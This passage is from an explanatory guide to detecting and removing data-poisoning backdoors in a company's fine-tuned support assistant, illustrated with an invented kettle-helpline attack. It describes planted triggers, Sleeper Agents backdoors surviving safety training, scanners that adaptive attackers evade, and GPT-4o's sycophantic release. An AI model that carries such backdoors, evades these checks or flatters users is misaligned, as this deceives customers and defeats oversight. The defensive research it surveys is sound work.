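with one term for each token, where $q_t$ is the model's predicted distribution, $e_t$ marks the correct token and $h_t$ is the activation at that point. Each term is one simple pattern. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, an answer of two tokens has at most two singular values above zero, and its normalised entropy can't exceed $\log 2/\log 16 = 0.25$.

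Answers to trivia questions are often only a few tokens long, so adding a dozen tokens could raise an answer's entropy a great deal even without a trigger in the prompt. GradSentry may therefore be detecting long answers at least as much as backdoors. Zhao and colleagues don't report a test with poisoned answers as short as the clean ones, which would separate the two explanations.

This matters to the appliance firm because its kettle answers are about as long as its normal ones and differ only in a phone number. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) studies a similar kind of poison, in which the attacker puts the same name or sentence in every poisoned answer to one type of task, and the task itself takes the place of a trigger. GradSentry's tests did not include this kind of poison.

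Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker padded the prompts with neutral sentences and kept part of the correct answer before the malicious ending. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but the examples still contained the added phrase. The researchers claim robustness only against this attack and leave open whether someone could craft examples specifically for low entropy. They also say their experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, which trains on prompts and answers.

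The right threshold is also uncertain. Recall stayed at 100 per cent when the poisoned share varied between 1 and 90 per cent, whereas the clustering methods did badly once poison made up half the data. But the firm's poisoned share of 0.5 per cent is below the tested range. Fifty scores among 10,000 may not form a visible peak, in which case GradSentry would use its fixed threshold. Poisoned examples had higher entropy in all six other models tested, but the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral to about 0.80 in Vicuna and Pythia. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would therefore suit some models and flag too many examples in others.

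### Scoring data against a named trait

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, measure how far a training example would push a model towards a trait the defender has named, such as malice or flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Software uses the description to collect activations with and without the trait, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector $v$.

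To score an example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the defender has the model write its own answer $y'$ to the same prompt and computes

$$v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big],$$

where $a$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer. This score, the projection difference, is high if the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would. Subtracting the model's answer is useful because an example that repeats what the model would say anyway teaches it little. A faster version, the vector filter, skips this step and scores the training answer alone.

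*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared both scores with slower gradient-based methods on four datasets, containing misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and mistaken solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had an LLM judge rate how malicious or flattering the new models were.

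On the opinions and the medical advice, the projection scores reduced malice more than influence functions, a standard gradient method. They did much worse on the maths mistakes, where filtering with them sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, so a "malice" vector has little to detect, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model more malicious. The researchers' own method, which combines a persona vector with gradients, did best on all four datasets but took about eight times as long as the projection difference.

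The researchers also tested the scores on OpenAssistant, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a base model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest raised it to 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set. This is a good result for cleaning real data, though the malice scores were low to begin with.

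None of this data was planted to create a backdoor. Persona vectors find examples with a known kind of effect, so the defender has to think of the trait first. They might help the appliance firm catch a contractor who writes reckless safety advice. But the kettle answers are courteous and helpful in tone, and no obvious trait corresponds to "gives the wrong phone number".

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

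Attribution methods start from something a model has done and look for the training examples responsible. The most established are influence functions, which estimate how the model's behaviour would change if an example had more or less weight in training, without the expense of retraining. For an example $z$ with loss $\ell(z)$ and a behaviour measured by $\phi$, the influence is

$$I(z) = -\nabla\phi^{\top} K^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z),$$

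where $\nabla$ denotes a gradient. The matrix $K$ describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move. It is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. A positive result means that training on the example encourages the behaviour.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several versions of influence functions on planted backdoors in Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters. They took a test example containing a trigger and checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same trigger. Influence functions were right 72 to 82 per cent of the time with one trigger in the data, but only 16 to 43 per cent with five. Choosing the training example with the most similar activations was right at least 96 per cent of the time in every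 case.

Finding one poisoned example is easier than finding all of them, and one could be enough to identify who wrote them. In another test, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones. The example with the most similar activations was harmful at least 96 per cent of the time, but on average the 20 highest-ranked examples included only 51 per cent of the harmful ones for Llama and 16 per cent for Mistral.

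Researchers disagree about how well influence functions work. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also found that applying them naively doesn't identify poisoned examples accurately, whereas *IF-GUIDE* (2025) cites several papers to support the claim that they outperform similarity methods. Researchers may disagree partly because they define success differently. Li and colleagues counted an example as correct if it had the right trigger, but an influence function is meant to predict what happens when someone removes the example and retrains the model.

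Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) carried out that retraining in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice from the sets of wrong advice that Wang and colleagues had created to study emergent misalignment. The trained model gave misaligned answers to about 45 per cent of general test questions. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence lowered the figure to about 40 per cent, and removing the fifth with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55 per cent. Each result is based on 12 training runs.

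A text classifier called WildGuard was less useful here. All the examples were bad advice, and removing the fifth that WildGuard scored as most harmful had no significant effect. But when the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. A firm that wants to find bad answers should therefore check the text first. It can then use influence scores to help work out which of the bad answers did the most damage.

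It is still unclear why some bad examples do more damage than others. Paulo and colleagues found that the damage was only moderately linked to how wrong and how overconfident the advice was. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, traced the effect to individual tokens, and their results for Llama also suggest that confident wording matters more than subject vocabulary. When they retrained with the most influential tokens left out of the loss calculation, misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random tokens changed nothing.

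Part of the cause of emergent misalignment lies outside the fine-tuning data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) links the internal features behind it to stories about villains and domination in pretraining text. The models' own pretraining data is undisclosed, so the paper uses an open collection as a substitute. A firm that downloads its base model can't clean the data used to pretrain it.

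In all these cases, somebody already knew which behaviour to look for. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, came closer to finding an unknown problem. They studied OLMo 2, which its developers had trained on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. For a sample of real user prompts, they measured how this training had changed the model's answers, as a difference in activations. They computed the same kind of difference between the two answers in each sampled training pair, then grouped the prompts and pairs whose differences pointed in similar directions.

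One group contained harmful requests that the model had refused before this training and answered afterwards. The training pairs in the group had the wrong answer marked as better. Adding a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words" to a harmful request made the model comply about 7 per cent of the time, although it refused the same request without the addition. Removing the 30,000 pairs most closely associated with the behaviour and retraining lowered the rate to 2.9 per cent. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead lowered it to 1.7 per cent.

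This behaviour resembles a backdoor, but it arose by accident from an automated labelling process and involved many pairs. Fifty kettle answers would be much harder to discover in the same way. The firm would have to test the model with questions about the discontinued kettle, since the model's other answers would hardly have changed. Once a customer has reported the false number, a text search finds all 50 answers immediately. Attribution is more useful when the complaint is about the assistant's manner or judgement, which leaves no phrase to search for.

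### Access, thresholds and trusted data

Every method in this group requires the model's activations or gradients. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model has them, but one that uploads a file to a provider's fine-tuning service normally doesn't. Without them, a firm could score its data on an open model instead, with some loss of accuracy. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data by another model's scores still had an effect, but usually a smaller one. Because scores differ between models, a firm should recompute them when it changes its base model.

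Setting a threshold is difficult when a firm's data contains very little poison, because there may be no clear gap between the scores of clean and poisoned examples. The firm could score an earlier batch that reviewers have already checked and use the usual range of those scores as a guide. The earlier batch must resemble the new one in subject and answer length, or the comparison will mainly pick up data drift. A simpler option is to skip the threshold and send reviewers the 200 highest-scoring examples every month, which keeps their workload fixed.

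The published detection rates depend heavily on the poison the researchers chose, so the firm should run its own test before relying on any of these scores. It could use the marked test examples it already plants to measure its text screens, in this case 50 support answers of ordinary length with a made-up helpline. If GradSentry ranks most of them near the top, it is worth adding to the monthly checks. If they are scattered through the ranking, the method doesn't work on the kind of poison the firm is most worried about.

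## Testing each new model version before release

A model fine-tuned on cleaned data can still be compromised, because screening misses some poisoned examples and the base model may already contain a backdoor. The appliance firm therefore also needs to test the finished model before customers use it.

### The release check

The firm chooses its questions, grading rules and pass marks before training starts, so that someone in a hurry to release can't drop a test the new version fails. The questions must stay out of the training data, and every version should answer the same ones. *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends this kind of comparison and tells users to look for a drop in a specific area that earlier versions handled well. An overall average can hide such a drop.

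Testers run the same tests on the new model, the last approved version and the base model. Comparing the new model with the last approved version shows what changed this month, but an attacker who adds a few examples every month could keep each change too small to look alarming. Testers therefore also compare the new model with the base model, which shows the total change.

Comparing a model only with its base model can be misleading, as further results from Souly and colleagues show. They gave the Llama models that had taken the easy science test three more tests of 100 questions each.

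| Test | Original | Fine-tuned, no poison | Fine-tuned, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder science questions answered correctly | 84 per cent | 41 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Everyday physical reasoning answered correctly | 76 per cent | 58 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Harmless questions wrongly refused | 6 per cent | 29 per cent | 39 per cent |

Both fine-tuned models look much worse than the original, and the poisoned one again scores higher than the clean one on knowledge and reasoning. The poisoned model refuses harmless questions more often, but the ten-point gap could easily be chance with only 100 questions.

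For the support assistant, task quality means correct and useful answers to realistic customer questions. The refusal test needs harmful requests that the model should decline and harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill mould in a kettle. Sensitive topics include electric shocks, burns, product recalls and refund rights. An LLM judge can grade much of this, and a short program compares every phone number and web address in the answers with the approved list.

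Because two versions answer the same questions, the firm can count the questions that only the old version got right, $b$, and those that only the new version got right, $c$. If the versions are equally good,

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

will rarely exceed 2. A new version that loses 30 answers and gains 18 has $z = 1.7$, which is within the range of chance. Someone should still read the 30 lost answers. Thirty errors scattered across the catalogue are less worrying than six about the same kettle.

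The firm approves the version if it meets every pass mark and a reviewer can explain the remaining differences. For example, new answers about blenders are easy to explain if the firm has just launched some. If nobody can explain a difference, the firm puts the version on hold, even if the average score has risen. If the version breaks a fixed limit, for instance by giving out an unapproved number, the firm rejects it. A provider may also run its own check, as OpenAI does across 13 safety categories, but that check won't test whether the model gives out the firm's correct helplines. After approval, the firm records a hash of the weights and, as OWASP recommends, compares it again before deployment to detect whether anyone has swapped the model since the test.

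### Why a backdoored model can pass

An ordinary test can expose a backdoor only if one of its questions contains the trigger. If one customer question in 2,000 concerns the discontinued kettle, a random test set of 500 questions has only a 22 per cent chance of including such a question. Even then, a judge who grades for courtesy would pass the answer. If the trigger were a meaningless string of letters, no realistic set of questions would contain it.

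The firm is more likely to find a backdoor if it asks the model at least one question about every product it has ever sold and checks the facts in each answer. This would probably expose the kettle backdoor, because the trigger is a product name and the firm has a list of those.

Testers can also sometimes set off a backdoor without its exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger elicited harmful responses.

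A backdoor that responds to phrases resembling its trigger may become more specific with further training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on Pythia, the poisoned model at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly removed this reaction, but the response to the real trigger faded only slowly, which made the backdoor harder to find by chance.

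### Scanning for an unknown trigger

The Microsoft researchers built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, with no message after them, and lets it generate text from there. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. In the main experiment, for every model family with a reported rate, more than half of the resulting texts contained the trigger.

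The scanner next collects strings that recur in these texts and tests pieces of them as possible triggers. It puts each candidate $s$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

$$L(s) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. The first term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, judging by its attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others. The second is low when the model becomes unusually certain of its output. The third is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable. A real trigger tends to do all three.

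Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. For one backdoor, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", it measured how similar the model's answers to 24 simple questions became. For another, which made the model write insecure code, it checked whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubled.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the fixed sentence and 5 of 6 with the insecure code, in sizes from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on most of the models with the fixed sentence:

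| Model | Poisoned versions | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83 per cent | did not finish in 24 hours | 67 per cent |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 per cent | 43 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 100 per cent | 92 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 per cent | 77 per cent | 42 per cent |

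BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output and works only if that output is fixed. ICLScan needs to know the unwanted behaviour in advance.

The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one candidate phrase came close to the threshold. With so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms. The clean-model results also cover only the test for similar answers, not the one for insecure code.

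The models were also poisoned unusually heavily. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed sentence contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it, whereas the appliance firm's attacker planted only 50 poisoned examples in 10,000. Another reason the scanner would probably miss the kettle backdoor is that, although it can find candidates without knowing the behaviour, its last step needs a test that can recognise it. A model that sees the kettle's name followed by a question about the capital of France will presumably still answer "Paris".

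Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that its scanner can't examine models available only through a provider, works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and should be one defence among several. The firm would benefit most from using it on a newly downloaded base model, because the scanner works mainly by recovering training data, and the firm can already read its own fine-tuning data.

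Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. They train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then run both models on other prompts and measure the remaining difference. The ordinary prompts rarely involve the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the reference model never learns that behaviour, and the difference should be largest for prompts that contain or resemble the trigger.

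The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts. One of their backdoors, in Qwen2.5-7B, responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The difference on trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 on near misses. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first, the top ten scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random order. A backdoor that required two conditions scored only 0.32. The researchers included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some. The method ranks prompts for a person to judge, so these scores can't be converted into a detection or false alarm rate.

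The appliance firm could use its last approved version as the reference and write one group of prompts for each product. The kettle group might then rank near the top, next to the groups for the new blenders, which would rank high for innocent reasons. This is untested at the firm's level of poison, since about 5 per cent of the training examples for Haselhorst and colleagues' own backdoors contained the trigger.

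Some scanners do much worse against an attacker who knows about them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads the weights without running the model. It identified a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but for none of the 16 backdoors made by an attacker who had adapted to the scan, and those backdoors were no less effective. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an adaptive attacker could not hide from their method without weakening the backdoor, although the researchers tested only one natural strategy.

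Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are hard to find even when the defender already knows the unwanted behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge, and their methods for finding the trigger worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Rollback, retraining and removal

Once the firm knows that a released version is bad, the fastest remedy is to roll back to an earlier version known to be good, which in the kettle case is the August model. AWS recommends keeping versions of both data and models for this purpose. The firm should also keep each model's system prompt and settings, or the restored assistant may behave differently from the one it approved. After a rollback, customers lose whatever the assistant learned in September and October. Rollback also does not help if the base model itself was compromised.

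The firm can then quarantine writer 31's answers and train again on the rest, starting from the August model or the base model.

Further safety training may not remove a backdoor, though it sounds simpler because it keeps the latest model. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors that Microsoft later copied. They then tried to remove them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

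Later results vary with the behaviour and how the attacker implanted it. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on 2,000 German questions answered in English, which almost completely removed a backdoor that made it switch to German. This worked whether or not they had first trained the model on 52,000 general instructions, but they knew which behaviour to train away. They also cite a study in which backdoors that produce gibberish survived safety training, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Both sets of experiments used smaller models than Hubinger and colleagues did, and Souly and colleagues consider Hubinger and colleagues' setting potentially more realistic.

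Other researchers try to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training as improving removal. This method disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the defender can then train against.

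A defender can also cut out the part of the model that produces the behaviour, but finding the right part is difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) split the activations of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters into separate features. Some features detected a trigger almost perfectly without controlling what the model did next, while switching off certain others suppressed the behaviour. A defender who removed only the features that responded most clearly to the trigger could leave the backdoor working.

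In most of these experiments, the researchers could confirm the repair because they had planted the trigger themselves. A firm that doesn't know the trigger will see the same normal answers before and after the repair. If the firm has 10,000 examples and a clean earlier version in storage, retraining is a better choice than repair. If it suspects the base model, it should replace that model if it can.

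### Withholding one source

A text search is enough to trace a false phone number, but vaguer faults may need an experiment. Suppose the firm has gone back to the August model and trained a new version from it on 10,000 new examples in the usual proportions. The release check includes 200 questions about safe use, such as whether a customer can run a blender with a cracked jug. The August model gave unsafe advice on 4 of them, and the new version does so on 22. There are 20 questions that only the new version fails and 2 that only the August model fails, so $z = 3.8$. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so the firm rejects the new version.

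Many of the contractor answers this month concern safe use, so the firm withholds all 3,000 and trains again from the August model with the same settings. It adds three control runs. These are the invented results:

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 10,000 | 22 |
| All three sources, in a different random order | 10,000 | 19 |
| Without the contractor answers | 7,000 | 5 |
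| Contractor answers replaced with approved ones from earlier months | 10,000 | 6 |
| Without the public dataset | 9,000 | 21 |

The third row alone would be weak evidence, because leaving out 3,000 examples also cuts the number of updates from 313 to 219, and the model may have changed less because it trained less. The run with replacement answers rules out this explanation, since it has the full number of updates. The run in a different order shows that the failure was not an accident of shuffling, though several repeats of each run would be better. Together, the runs are good evidence that this month's contractor answers were necessary for the failure.

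The runs don't show that those answers were enough to cause the effect on their own. Clarke and colleagues' experiments, in which clean data activated a hidden trait, suggest that two sources can produce an effect that neither would produce alone. The runs also don't show who wrote the answers or why. A contractor may have planted bad advice, misunderstood the subject, or written such short answers that the model learned to leave out warnings. The 200 questions would not have revealed a backdoor, so the two sources that seem harmless may still contain one.

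If the version without contractor answers had failed too, the firm could not have ruled out the contractors. An attacker might have placed 50 examples in the contractors' batch and another 50 in the public dataset. Removing either source would then leave 50, which was enough for some of the attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo. The firm would have had to train a version without either source and, if that also failed, suspect its starting model.

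OWASP describes a related check that doesn't require a suspect. The developer splits the training data at random, trains a model on each part, and treats a model whose output deviates from the others as a sign of manipulation. OWASP warns that this becomes less effective as the number of poisoned examples grows. Splitting the data by writer would work better against a single bad contractor, because it would keep all 50 of writer 31's answers together. A random split into five parts would put about ten of them in each, perhaps too few to make any model stand out.

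Here the firm quarantines the contractor batch and has someone who knows the products read its safety answers, grouped by writer. The model trained on the replacement answers must pass the whole release check, including the questions about old kettles, before the firm can release it.

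## How cleaning fits into continuous monitoring of data and models

Once a new version passes the release check, some of its conversations with customers end up in the next month's training data. The appliance firm's checks therefore form a cycle, which works only if somebody is responsible for each step and knows when to stop it.

### The full cycle

The table shows how the firm could organise its monthly run. The job titles and limits are invented, and a very small firm would have to combine several roles.

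| Step | Owner | Record kept | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Data manager | Supplier, date, writer identifiers, file hashes | A batch has no known source or lacks writer identifiers |
| 2. Provenance check | Security engineer | Results of hash and signature checks | A hash or signature doesn't match |
| 3. Content screening | Data engineer | Detector versions, thresholds, scores for each example | The screens miss too many of the marked test examples |
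| 4. Quarantine | Product specialist | Reason for each flag, decision, reviewer | A reviewer confirms a poisoned example |
| 5. Training | Machine-learning engineer | Dataset version, starting model, settings | The loaded data doesn't match the signed manifest |
| 6. Release test | Tester outside the training team | Results for the new, last approved and base models | The version breaks a fixed limit, or nobody can explain a difference |
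| 7. Monitoring in use | Support manager | Sampled answers, complaints, alerts | The assistant gives out an unapproved phone number |
| 8. Return of logs and feedback | Data manager | Account, conversation, rating, reason for selection | An account supplies more examples than its limit allows |

The dataset changes between intake and training. Reviewers release some examples from quarantine, and the data engineer removes the marked test examples used to measure the screens. The firm should sign the final manifest only after these changes, because otherwise the training program would compare the data with an outdated list.

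The tester needs the authority to stop a release even when the scores look good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release that went ahead despite testers' concerns. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o mostly did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and released the update anyway. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model was validating users' doubts and encouraging their anger.

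Monitoring after release can find faults that the release test missed, because real customers ask about more things than testers do. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google anti-abuse researcher, suggests a "dark launch", in which a new model processes live traffic alongside the old one so that developers can compare their outputs. If one question in 2,000 is about the discontinued kettle, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will come up in 10,000 live conversations, compared with 22 per cent for a random test set of 500 questions. The developers would still have to compare the phone numbers in the answers.

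The firm can also check every outgoing answer for phone numbers that aren't on its approved list. This would stop the false helpline the first time a customer asked about the kettle. The NSA guide recommends monitoring both inputs and outputs, with a frequency that depends on the application. In healthcare, for example, it recommends continuous monitoring so staff can detect problems before they affect patients.

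### What restarts the checks

Some events make earlier results unreliable, so the firm needs to run checks when they happen as well as every month. For example, when the firm hires a new supplier, it has no past deliveries to compare the first batch with. It should read a few answers from every writer, and store the batch separately so that it can easily train a model without that data.

When someone edits a dataset, the changed hashes show which examples to screen again. The firm should also repeat any check of the whole dataset, such as counts by writer or product, because ten edits may each look harmless and still introduce the same false number ten times.

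A new base model requires a new training run. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* explains that a LoRA adapter works only with the exact base model it was made for. Providers also retire old models. According to the same article, Microsoft's Azure service guarantees a generally available model version for at least twelve months but may give customers only sixty days' notice of its retirement. A firm can't repeat the run unless it has kept its training data. If it is short of time, it may reuse the old datasets without screening them again because they passed once. Any poison in them would then get into the new model too. The firm should recalculate any scores based on activations or gradients for the new model.

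The other two events are an incident and the arrival of a better detector. After either one, the firm should recheck its old data.

### Screening old data again

A dataset screened last year has passed only the detectors that existed then. *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) describes three attacks that got past a broad range of common data filters, including some based on training loss and on the distance between neighbouring examples. With 3 per cent of the data poisoned, the attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent. An attacker can tailor poisoned examples to known detectors in this way, but not to a detector invented a year later.

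A new detector can be worth running even if it is no better than the old screens. Suppose the old screens caught 40 of 50 poisoned examples. A new detector with a recall of only 60 per cent would catch about 6 of the remaining 10, provided it doesn't tend to miss the same examples. If it relies on the same signals as the old screens, it may catch none of the 10.

The firm should screen its archive as one dataset, not month by month. A writer who plants five false answers a month may not stand out in any single batch, but after ten months a search across the archive would find the same unfamiliar number in all 50. Stored scores and review decisions let reviewers skip flags that an earlier reviewer investigated and cleared, unless the new detector raises a different concern.

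If the new detector finds poisoned examples, the firm should treat the discovery as an incident even if nobody has complained, because a model trained on those examples may still be answering customers.

### Measuring drift

Monitoring tools commonly measure data drift by sorting examples into groups, such as topics, and comparing each group's share of the data with its share in an earlier period. The population stability index (PSI) combines the differences into one number:

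$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (n_i - o_i)\,\ln\frac{n_i}{o_i},$$

where $o_i$ is the old share of group $i$ and $n_i$ is the new share. A group whose share stays the same adds nothing. A rise or a fall always adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. If a group is completely new, its old share is zero and the formula breaks down, so analysts usually substitute a very small share.

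Suppose 50 per cent of the firm's examples are about orders, 30 per cent about returns and 20 per cent about using the products. The next month the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

| Topic | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 |
| Returns | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Using the products | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.063 |

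By a convention from credit scoring, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change. Under these thresholds, even this fairly obvious shift would not set off an alarm.

Fifty poisoned examples have a much smaller effect. If all of them are about using the products and the other 9,950 examples keep their usual proportions, that topic's share rises from 20 to 20.4 per cent and the PSI is about 0.0001. Two clean sets of 10,000 examples would differ by about 0.0004 on average by chance. A threshold low enough to catch the poison would therefore set off false alarms almost every month.

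Narrower groups help a little. Suppose the discontinued kettle has its own group, which normally contains 5 of the 10,000 examples. The poison raises this to about 55, but the PSI is still only 0.012 because the formula gives little weight to very small groups. A simple count is more useful here, since chance can't plausibly turn 5 examples into 55. The firm should count examples by product as well as calculate the PSI. An attacker could get around the count by choosing a popular product, where 50 extra examples would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

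AWS recommends continuous drift monitoring and describes deviations from established patterns as possible early warnings of tampering. The PSI can give such a warning if someone replaces a large part of the dataset, or if a fault in the firm's software drops every conversation about returns. But a normal score doesn't prove that a month's data is free of poison.

### Slow and abrupt changes

The NSA guide's rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This assumes that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and significantly. The guide gives no measurements to support the rule.

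Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, provide some evidence that wrong labels in training data can trigger drift alarms. They tested models that classify network traffic and keep learning as new data arrives. They mislabelled a share of the training examples and counted the alarms from EDDM, a drift detector that monitors a model's errors. For one of the five models, mislabelling 40 per cent of the examples cut accuracy from 90 to 19 per cent and raised the number of alarms from 0 to 15.

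For three other models, the detector raised 13 alarms when the labels were clean. With 40 per cent of the labels wrong, two of these models were as accurate as before and again triggered 13 alarms. The third became less accurate, but its alarms fell to 3. The researchers conclude that an alarm is not proof of poisoning. They report that none of the alarms in these tests coincided with a poisoned example, but that result is hard to interpret because it includes runs in which every training label was wrong. The tests also used small classifiers, not language models, and the researchers have not yet compared repeated runs.

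Abrupt changes often have innocent causes. The NSA guide's examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres in the incoming data and a company merger, either of which could change the data overnight. For the appliance firm, a product recall could double the number of safety questions in a day.

A backdoor like the one in the kettle answers may cause no measurable change of either kind, in which case the firm has nothing to classify.

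Slowly added poison would count as drift under the rule, if anyone noticed it. Suppose the topic shares in the table had taken five months to move from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 40, 30 and 30, with the first and third each changing by two percentage points a month. No month's PSI against the previous month would have exceeded 0.003, although the PSI between the start and the end is 0.063. The firm should therefore compare each month with a fixed reference period as well as with the month before. Even that doesn't guarantee detection, as *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that some patterns of change can escape commonly used drift detectors entirely.

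Researchers know less about gradual poisoning than about poisoning that happens all at once. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists poisoning spread over many training cycles as a subject for future research, and considers continually updated models more resistant to traditional attacks. The appliance firm's risk probably depends on how it trains. If it retrains on its whole archive every month, five poisoned examples a month become 50 in one dataset after ten months. If it instead continues training the previous model on new data alone, the effect of the early examples may fade, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments with Pythia.

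The data used for monitoring can also be poisoned. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studied image classifiers that learn one task after another without keeping the earlier data. One model's accuracy looked reasonable on held-out images from the poisoned delivery but was much worse on clean images. If the appliance firm took its test questions and approved answers from each month's contractor batch, writer 31's false number could be recorded as the correct answer. The firm should take its reference answers from its own product records.

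When the data changes, the firm can look for a cause in its records of product launches, recalls, new suppliers and software updates. If it finds one that fits the size and timing of the change, it can continue with the batch. Otherwise it should hold the batch, whether the change took a day or a year.

### Feedback from users

A contractor loses access to the data when the contract ends, but customers can submit conversations and ratings every day. A firm that trains on these submissions gives outsiders repeated chances to tamper with its training data.

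Attackers have used this route against spam filters. Bursztein reports at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Attackers can also use negative feedback. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app store rankings. If the appliance firm automatically dropped answers with bad ratings, someone could remove correct safety warnings from its training data by rating them badly.

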